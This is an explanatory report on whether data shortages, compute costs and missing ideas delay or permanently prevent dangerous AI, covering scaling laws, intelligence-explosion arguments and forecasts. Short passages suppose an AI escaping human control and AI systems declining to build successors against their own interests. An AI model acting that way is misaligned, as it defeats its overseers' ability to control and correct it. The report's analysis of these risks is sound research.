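# Short-term and long-term limits on AI progress: whether shortages of data and missing ideas delay dangerous AI by decades or prevent it for millennia

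## What the question asks

Limits on AI progress are obstacles that slow or stop improvements in what artificial intelligence systems can do. People most often cite a shortage of training text, flaws in the design of present systems, and the cost of chips and electricity. These limits matter for AI risk because many researchers worry that a capable enough system could severely harm humanity if it were misused or had the wrong aims. An obstacle might delay that danger or prevent it altogether. These two outcomes call for quite different preparations, but much public discussion fails to distinguish them.

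The claim that AI will run out of data is the most common example of a short-term limit being treated as a permanent one. In June 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, forecast that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, warned that the field might then struggle to keep up its current pace (Fortune, 2024). Within weeks, the forecast was circulating under a headline about a brick wall where AI "can't get smarter", which This Week Health's *AI Appears to Rapidly Be Approaching Brick Wall* credits to the website Futurism. The headline turned a forecast about when progress might slow into a claim about whether it can continue. In the excerpt published with the headline in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Appears to Rapidly Be Approaching Brick Wall* (2024), Besiroglu said that without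 enough data you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", which is a much weaker claim than that AI can't get smarter. The Asia Business Daily's *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence* also starts from a shrinking supply of training data and goes on to ask whether AI can progress indefinitely.

Iris van Rooij of Radboud University in the Netherlands and her co-authors argue, in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, that nobody will ever have enough computing power to create human-level general intelligence by machine learning. Van Rooij calls the project "impossible", according to the Dutch-language technology magazine Computable. If they are right, the limit will still hold in a thousand years. Epoch AI's forecast would not support their argument even if it proved correct to the month, because the forecast rests on an estimate of how much text is on the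 internet, while their argument rests on a mathematical proof about computation.

### How a model is made

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The architecture is the design of the layers and connections, and does not include the network's size or the data that shape its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the transformer, the architecture behind most leading systems. The transformer's distinguishing part is an "attention" mechanism, which gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the current step.

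The model reads text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes trillions of them. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Researchers track the model's progress by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which they compute on text the model has not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.1. At one in four the loss would be about 1.4, so lower is better.

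Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did. Sometimes people judge the attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them, because a proof or a piece of code either passes a test or fails it. Training with these automatic checks helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per question.

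All of this uses computing power, or compute. Developers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Progress can be limited at any of these points. Pretraining needs text. Reinforcement learning needs much less text, but it needs tasks whose results can be checked, and people with rare skills have to write many of them. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such tasks for leading laboratories, complains that the world has a limited number of top specialists in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. A fault in the architecture or learning method is a different problem. If a system cannot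 keep learning after its training ends, more text alone will not give it that ability. Poor sample efficiency, meaning that a system learns little from a given amount of data, is partly a data problem and partly a fault in the method, since a better method would let the system learn more from the same text. Compute depends on chips, power stations and investors.

A shortage of one input to AI progress usually leaves the others growing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. They put the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the fall in the compute needed for a given performance, at about threefold a year, though the evidence allows anything from two to six. Together, these make the effective size of a training run grow roughly fifteenfold a year, or tenfold about every ten months. Performance tends to improve by a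 predictable amount with each tenfold increase. If the supply of compute stopped growing altogether, better algorithms alone would still deliver a tenfold increase about every 25 months. That estimate is probably generous, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on the same chips. Even so, progress would slow markedly rather than stop.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

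Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on it at its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. On 10 November 2026 the expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI still warned that scaling, the building of AI with ever more data and compute, was running short of new high-quality data and had become too expensive. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel as saying that AI was also "not yet paying its way". The warning is compatible with the rising scores, because the panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, and the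 index suggests that much of the recent progress already came from something other than scale. Developers may have hit a data shortage in 2024 and got round it, or they may simply have found something that worked better.

### AGI, dangerous capability and two kinds of limit

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but other definitions differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation that needs it. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, learning and social cognition, and compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have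 at least finished secondary school. A system could beat the median adult on all ten and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. AI could easily meet these standards years apart, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which one the forecaster used.

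An AI system could be dangerous without meeting any of these definitions. A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system do severe harm to humanity as a whole if it were misused or had the wrong aims. Some such capabilities may be narrow. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A system could be expert at that and still fail at much ordinary office work. An AI that escaped human control and stayed out of it would presumably need a wider range of skills, including long-term planning and the ability to act without help. Even a sound argument that machines can never match all of human cognition would not rule out dangerous AI, because machines could still match or exceed humans in the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe.

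A limit on AI progress is temporary if new methods or more resources can overcome it within years or decades, and lasting if it would hold for centuries or longer whatever effort people made. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the shortage of text would delay AI only until somebody invents a method that learns more from less data, as the human brain already does. If that argument is right, the shortage looks temporary.

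How long a limit has already lasted is a poor guide to whether it is temporary. Bengio and colleagues offer the speed of passenger aircraft as a precedent for stalled AI. That speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, where it has stayed for more than sixty years. Physics allows faster airliners, since Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound for a quarter of a century. Fuel, noise and ticket prices keep airliners at 500 knots. By the definitions above, this is a temporary limit that nobody has found worth removing. AI may meet obstacles of that kind, although the incentive to remove them would be much larger.

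A lasting limit is harder to argue for than a temporary one, because the argument has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. The main objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book, is that they show the task to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but do not exclude theories of some other kind. If this objection holds, their argument establishes a limit only for today's mathematics, and that limit may be temporary.

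### AI research done by AI

Optimists about progress expect AI itself to overcome several of these limits. Once AI systems can design better AI systems, the improved systems can design the next ones, and progress may accelerate. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the possible rapid rise in ability an "intelligence explosion". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine the version that needs no additional chips. "Software" has a broad meaning in this debate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses it for every source of progress other than extra compute, including training data.

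Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in step with software quality. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. If doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles software quality, each doubling in quality comes sooner than the last and progress keeps speeding up. If it less than doubles quality, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades. Eth and Davidson think, based on past rates of improvement in algorithms, that the first case is possible. They also consider two things that could slow progress, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the costly experiments often needed to test an idea, and they believe that workarounds for both are possible.

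The harder objection is that much of the data needed to train such systems does not exist. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that a system would have to learn even the skills of AI research from experience, and that much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He argues that collecting enough footage would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and such frictions would lengthen the takeoff by several years. Davidson replies that an AI that had learned to learn efficiently would need only a little real-world data, and that with so much money at stake the market will find a way to supply it. Neither describes a lasting limit, and they differ over timing. One side expects the world to start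 changing within months of automated AI research, while the other allows for five years, twenty, or more.

### Three horizons

Whether a delay of that length matters depends on how far ahead one looks. Three horizons, counted from December 2026, are enough to separate the cases: ten years (2036), a century (2126) and a thousand years (3026). An obstacle that prevents AGI for the next twenty years rules it out by 2036, but leaves eighty years of the century in which AGI could still appear. It takes up two per cent of the thousand years. A lasting limit rules out AGI by both 2036 and 2126, and by 3026 too if it lasts long enough.

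The evidence also differs by timescale. A forecast for the next ten years can use trends in chips, electricity, data and spending, though these still leave a wide range of outcomes open. Bengio and colleagues judge that the main inputs can keep growing exponentially until about 2030, yet they consider everything from a standstill to systems that outperform people at most cognitive work plausible by that year. These trends can't be extended over a century. AI research is only about seventy years old, so a forecast to 2126 covers a longer period than the field's whole history and has to rest on how often determined researchers solve problems of this kind. Over a thousand years even that record is thin, and the forecast depends on what physics and mathematics allow and whether people keep trying. Somebody who thinks the data shortage is serious can therefore consistently believe that AGI is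 unlikely by 2036 and close to certain by 3026.

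## The argument that obstacles delay dangerous AI without preventing it

Many people who expect AI to run short of data or money still expect it to become dangerous in the end. Their reasoning fits into five premises:

1. General intelligence is physically possible, and it needs little data and little power. Human brains have it, and a whole human body runs on about 100 watts.
2. People will keep trying to build machines that have it.
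3. Neither a lasting limit nor any other event will stop them before they succeed.
4. Machines that match people can go on improving until they far surpass them.
5. AI that far surpasses people would be dangerous unless somebody made it safe.

If all five premises are true, AI will eventually have dangerous capability, and a temporary limit can only change when that happens. The argument depends mostly on the premise that nothing will stop the researchers before they succeed, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The main reason to believe that premise is the brain. If brains already have general intelligence, then general intelligence can't violate any law of nature.

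### Three versions

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come before long, AI+ soon after it, and AI++ soon after that, in each case "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters such as nuclear war, disinclination (people could build the machine but don't want to) and active prevention.

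The narrow definition matters because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were simply anything that prevents AI++. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources is a borderline case, because it might keep people from using an ability or might mean that they never had it.

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gives the argument a more popular form in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He imagines two doors. Behind one, computers permanently stop improving, which Harris thinks only the destruction of civilisation as we know it could cause. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than they are. Harris assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.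 His argument doesn't depend on the speed of improvement, and he tells his audience that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

Taken literally, that claim is wrong, because progress can continue forever without machines reaching human intelligence. This would happen if each decade of research closed half of the remaining gap. Harris's argument therefore depends on the assumption that improvements won't level off below the human level. The brain provides some support for this assumption, since it shows that a physical system can be as intelligent as a human. But a particular method can have a lower limit, and researchers might spend a long time approaching that limit before anyone finds a better method.

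In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to shortages of data and electricity, which they say more efficient methods can end. They note that the human body runs on 100 watts, that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If both trends held, the energy needed for that performance would fall by roughly three quarters a year.

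Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s came when public funders lost patience with AI that did not work. Private investors now fund AI, and it earns revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that present techniques may stop producing progress and give humanity a respite. They expect the respite to end because researchers would turn to the next obstacle, and *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It) describes researchers as "pretty good at that".

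### What a brain proves

The existence proof is solid on power, because the 100 watts cover the whole body and the brain alone needs much less. In the discussion of the essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a computational neuroscientist who rejects most of the case for runaway AI estimates that the brain uses 12 watts.

The comparison of data is weaker, because evolution has shaped the wiring of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. The same neuroscientist suggests that this may have worked like pretraining, with childhood experience only fine-tuning the result, and notes that many animals can function from their first day of life. If so, the words a child hears are only part of the information that shaped the adult brain. The brain is still proof that a learner with the right starting structure needs little data, but finding that structure might take a great deal of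 effort.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power people would need if they had to find intelligence the way evolution did. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵ and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. They got 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the detail of each simulated neuron. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving by a factor of ten every 6.7 years, and a century of improvement at that rate would not quite reach the low end of the range.

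A year at the low end comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, trillions of times more than the 10²⁶ or so in today's largest training runs. Engineers could skip much of this, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it shaped other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and they doubted that it would be enough. The argument therefore depends on people finding a way to produce intelligence with far less computation than evolution used.

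Some critics deny that the brain proves anything about machines. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could then build machines that use those processes, since his argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer. The philosopher John Searle objects that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. This objection hardly matters for risk, because a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

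A more recent denial comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who accept in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the brain is entirely physical. They point out that an exact simulation would require the equations governing a brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and they argue that nobody can obtain these. They may well be right about exact simulation, but Chalmers needs only a copy good enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and machine learning doesn't begin with a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argue on mathematical grounds that a machine can't learn human abilities from past data, and the existence of brains does not refute that.

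Even a perfect copy of a brain would only match a human. To argue that AI could go further, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. But if a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, he thinks people could probably soon improve it.

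Diminishing returns could still undermine this. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on forever, which compounds to a total gain of only about 21%. He doubts that returns would shrink so fast, because a modest difference in ability can separate a person who designs a computer from one who designs nothing important. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts instead that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has all human knowledge in their head. Its main reason is that new knowledge requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow down but a weaker reason to expect a ceiling, and it would be quite a coincidence if the ceiling were so close to the level that evolution reached.

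### Birds and the date of flight

Birds showed people that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, argued in 1976 that animal brains should likewise give us great confidence of achieving machine intelligence "in short order". But birds were just as good a proof in ancient Rome as in 1900. A Roman who reasoned that flight was possible and that people wanted it and would keep trying would have been right, but would have had to wait some 1,900 years. The first powered flights came on 17 December 1903, according to American Heritage.

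Forecasts made close to the first flight were little better. Ten weeks before it, *The New York Times* accepted that a flying machine might come eventually and tried to estimate the date from evolution. The newspaper supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years. If Anyone Builds It quotes the passage in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* Wilbur Wright admitted in a 1908 speech, which Aviation Quotations reprints, that in 1901 he had told his brother men would not fly for 50 years. (Yudkowsky and Soares give his forecast as a thousand years.) All of these forecasters had seen birds, so seeing birds can't explain why some estimates were better than others.

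Engines may have been what held back powered flight. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo collected power-to-weight figures for engines of the period and found that flight arrived around the time they matched bird muscle. He concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who flew first, while engines determined the decade. An existence proof such as birds might therefore give a rough date for a technology if we also know which quantity has to reach the biological level.

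For AI, Kokotajlo's candidates are the size of the neural network and the length of its training, with a human brain and a human lifetime as benchmarks. The evidence is weak, as he says, because flight is a single case and nobody has established that size and training time are the right quantities for intelligence. The Sun is a less encouraging precedent. It shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without building a commercial power station. The Sun's gravity confines its fuel, and no reactor can reproduce that gravity. A natural example proves that something is possible under nature's conditions, but engineers may have to achieve it under different ones.

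People often argue that AI is far off because brains learn from much less data than machines do. Kokotajlo replies that people who make this argument have to show both that AI needs this efficiency and that researchers won't find it soon. Birds are more energy-efficient than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency. They did need control in the air, which turned out not to be very hard to achieve.

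### Would we notice if intelligence were nearly impossible?

Chalmers also argues from evolution that because a blind process produced human intelligence, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument faces the problem of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, intelligence evolves fairly easily and appears on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. In both worlds, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce lives on a planet where it evolved. Our own existence would look the same either way, so it seems to be no evidence of the difficulty.

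Brains show that intelligence is possible, however lucky we were to get them. But the objection weakens the further claim that the problem can't be very difficult. If intelligence took that much luck, human researchers might search for a very long time.

The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of these people learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads but only one person in a hundred is on tails, so she should put the chance of heads at 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence already favours tails by a hundred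 to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. That cancels the hundred-to-one evidence for heads from her room number, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption gives a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in favour of intelligence being easy to evolve, which fully answers the objection. Many people will find that too good to be true. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

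Without the rule, one needs evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed memory and tool use separately. This suggests that evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. Going from crow-level to human-level intelligence might have, since only humans have done it, although they may have prevented other species from doing so by occupying the niche first.

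The timing of human evolution provides another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion. Suppose that evolution had to pass a number of "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80% of the habitable period, so of the planets that complete all n steps while habitable, a share of about 0.8ⁿ would do so this early. That share is 21% for seven steps and practically zero for a hundred.

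A long chain of lucky accidents is therefore unlikely. A few individual steps could still have been astronomically improbable, but Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If the improbable steps came earlier, for example in the chemistry of the first cells, AI developers don't have to repeat them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it.

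Evidence from AI itself, which avoids this problem, has grown much stronger since 2012. Machines now talk, draw and write code, and no selection effect guaranteed that they would. Current AI systems are probably better evidence than octopuses of how difficult the remaining steps are.

### Whether people will keep trying

The motive to develop AI looks strong enough for the next decade. The premise is harder to assess over centuries, but it doesn't require continuous research. Work can stop for fifty years and start again if the knowledge survives. Because developers need to succeed only once, a halt prevents dangerous AI only if it covers every group able to do the work and never ends.

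However, the cost of further progress could outgrow demand, as happened with faster airliners. Cheap AI of about human ability might satisfy most customers, though competing governments and armies would probably still want more capable AI.

The three versions differ most on whether AI development might be deliberately stopped. Harris sees "no brake to pull". Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to defeat his argument, if anything does. People might lose their enthusiasm as the machines came closer, or governments might ban the work, though he doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed the question at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. He adds that AI+ systems, which would already be cleverer than people, could themselves decline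 to build successors if they were designed that way or judged that successors would be against their interests.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to drive onward "unless and until humanity steps in", and they wrote their book to persuade humanity to step in with a ban. The premise that AI research will continue is therefore a forecast about human choices, and people who believe the rest of the argument may try to make that forecast wrong. A war or some other disaster could also end technological progress before AI becomes dangerous.

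### Whether great ability means danger

Harris worries that machines could become so much more competent than people that a slight difference in goals would be enough to destroy us, though he doesn't expect them to turn malevolent. He compares this to the way people who don't hate ants still kill them without qualms to put up a building. Speed alone might create such a gap in competence. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good researchers could do some 20,000 years of their thinking in a week. The speedup applies only to thinking, so a month-long experiment would still take a month.

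*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to confer that much power. Even a system a thousand times smarter than a human couldn't forecast the weather far ahead, because it would lack the necessary measurements. Unpredictability limits what any planner can achieve, but it limits both sides of a conflict, and an AI would only have to plan better than its human opponents. The essay also sets aside narrower dangers, such as engineered pathogens, which don't depend on superhuman foresight, so AI could be dangerous even if the essay were right about everything else.

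Chalmers raises the subtler difficulty that the abilities that improve fastest may not be the ones that matter for danger. A system might keep improving at programming, and use this skill to build systems that program even better, without gaining much skill at war or politics. He expects enough abilities to improve together for the outcome to be important, but treats this as an open question. It is probably the weakest point in the argument that more intelligent AI would be dangerous.

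An AI that could devastate humanity has dangerous capability as defined here, even if it reliably would not do so, just as a well-guarded nuclear weapon is still a weapon. If the argument is right, such systems will exist. Whether they do any harm depends on how well people control them and what aims they have, and Chalmers thinks the result could as easily be the end of disease and poverty. Harris points out that nobody knows how long it will take to make them safe.

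### What "eventually" leaves open

Chalmers stipulates the time scales in his argument. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and he chose both to be cautious. The draft of a later book, *Ethics and Superintelligence*, keeps his premises and conclusion but changes the periods to 150 years and two decades, which doesn't affect the logic. In 2010, Chalmers gave his own estimate: he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He was cautious because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and because most neuroscientists, as far as he could tell, thought it too optimistic to predict that a whole brain would be simulated soon.

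In the slides for *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats the probability of AI by 2040, by 2100 and by 3000 as separate questions, which the word "eventually" combines. He describes the last as "mostly theoretical interest". The argument bears most directly on that last question. Someone who expects dangerous capability in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2500 can agree on all five premises while disagreeing about how long the temporary limits will last. They would have to examine the limits themselves to settle that disagreement.

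## Shortage of training data

Researchers have measured the supply of text better than any other limit on AI progress. They know roughly how much text exists and how fast developers are using it up, and they have a formula that relates the amount of text a model is trained on to how well it predicts new text.

### How text limits a model

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights) and the largest had more than 16 billion. Each model read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted one equation, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to the pretraining losses:

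L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. It is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word will follow "she ordered a". The term A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited text. A bigger model reduces only the first of these terms, so if D stops growing, buying more chips will not reduce the second.

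The size of that penalty depends on the constants, and DeepMind's were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and fitted the equation again. They got a noticeably different answer. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. The re-estimated equation is:

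L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Under this equation, doubling the text always cuts the data penalty by 22%. The table gives the penalty for three amounts of text.

| Training text | Data penalty, re-estimated constants | Data penalty, DeepMind's constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3, 2024) | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 300 trillion tokens (roughly the usable public stock) | 0.011 | 0.031 |
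| 3,000 trillion tokens (all online text, private messages included) | 0.005 | 0.016 |

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its limited size and limited training text each add 0.032 to its loss. If no more text is available, making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.018, and another tenfold increase would lower it by a further 0.008. Increasing size alone could never lower the loss by more than 0.032 in total, half of what would be possible with unlimited text as well. The gains from pretraining would therefore shrink gradually over several generations of models.

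A developer who runs out of text at 300 trillion tokens is better off, because more text could lower the model's loss by at most 0.011. With DeepMind's constants, the possible reduction is three times as large. Both figures are uncertain, since 300 trillion tokens is 600 times more than any model used to fit the equation was trained on. In two sets of tests in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula had less than half the Chinchilla law's error when predicting the results of training runs with more text.

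The equation also assumes that text quality and the training method stay the same. Improving either changes the constants, which is how several of the ways around the shortage work.

### The forecast, looked back on

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) originally forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections. The revised version therefore dropped the two classes and estimated a single stock of usable public text, which it expected developers to use up between 2026 and 2032.

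Villalobos and colleagues calculated the stock of text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without harming the model. They also thought that training on the same text several times was equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Middle values for the two adjustments, a fifth for usable text and a little under four for repetition, reduce the 510 trillion to about 400 trillion, the figure at which the paper's projections cross. Epoch AI's summary of the work put the stock at about 300 trillion.

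The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection from computing power, which slows after 2030. In their median case, training sets reach the size of the available stock of text in 2028. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the scaling law recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, this would happen about a year sooner.

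As of December 2026, the 2022 version's date has passed and the 2024 version's window has just opened. What little developers publish fits the trend. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times what Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. The leading American laboratories keep their figures secret. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han mention in passing that large models can now take in hundreds of trillions of tokens, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). If some developers do train on that much, they have already reached the estimated stock, presumably by repeating data and adding machine-written text.

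Nobody outside the laboratories can therefore say whether the text has run out when Villalobos and colleagues predicted. Progress has not stopped, which is consistent with their view that developers would probably find other sources of data before a shortage stopped it.

### Ways round the shortage

The cheapest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text, or adding computer code, made up for removing as much as three quarters of the text. But a model learns less from each repetition. Patel and Han point to evidence that training dozens of times on a small, carefully chosen collection works worse than training on a larger, messier one. Even if repetition multiplied the effective supply of text by five, that would cover less than two years of growth at the historical rate, and the forecast had already included it.

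Private text would postpone the shortage by about as little. Social networks and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), which would delay it by a year and a half. Using this text would grossly violate people's privacy, and its ownership is split among several rival companies. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Any fixed addition to the stock would help only briefly, because demand multiplies every year.

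AI models can generate large amounts of text to train on. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works much better where a computer can check it. A developer can have a model attempt a million mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that pass, and train the next model on those. The check adds information about which attempts were right, which the first model lacked. In an extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing itself, according to Transformer. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether synthetic data could work as well for legal argument or history, where no program can reliably tell good work from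 bad. Patel and Han still list this as an open question in 2026.

Reinforcement learning has done the most to keep AI improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index is about the same size, so nearly all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possible without better pretraining.

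Progress seems to have sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both.

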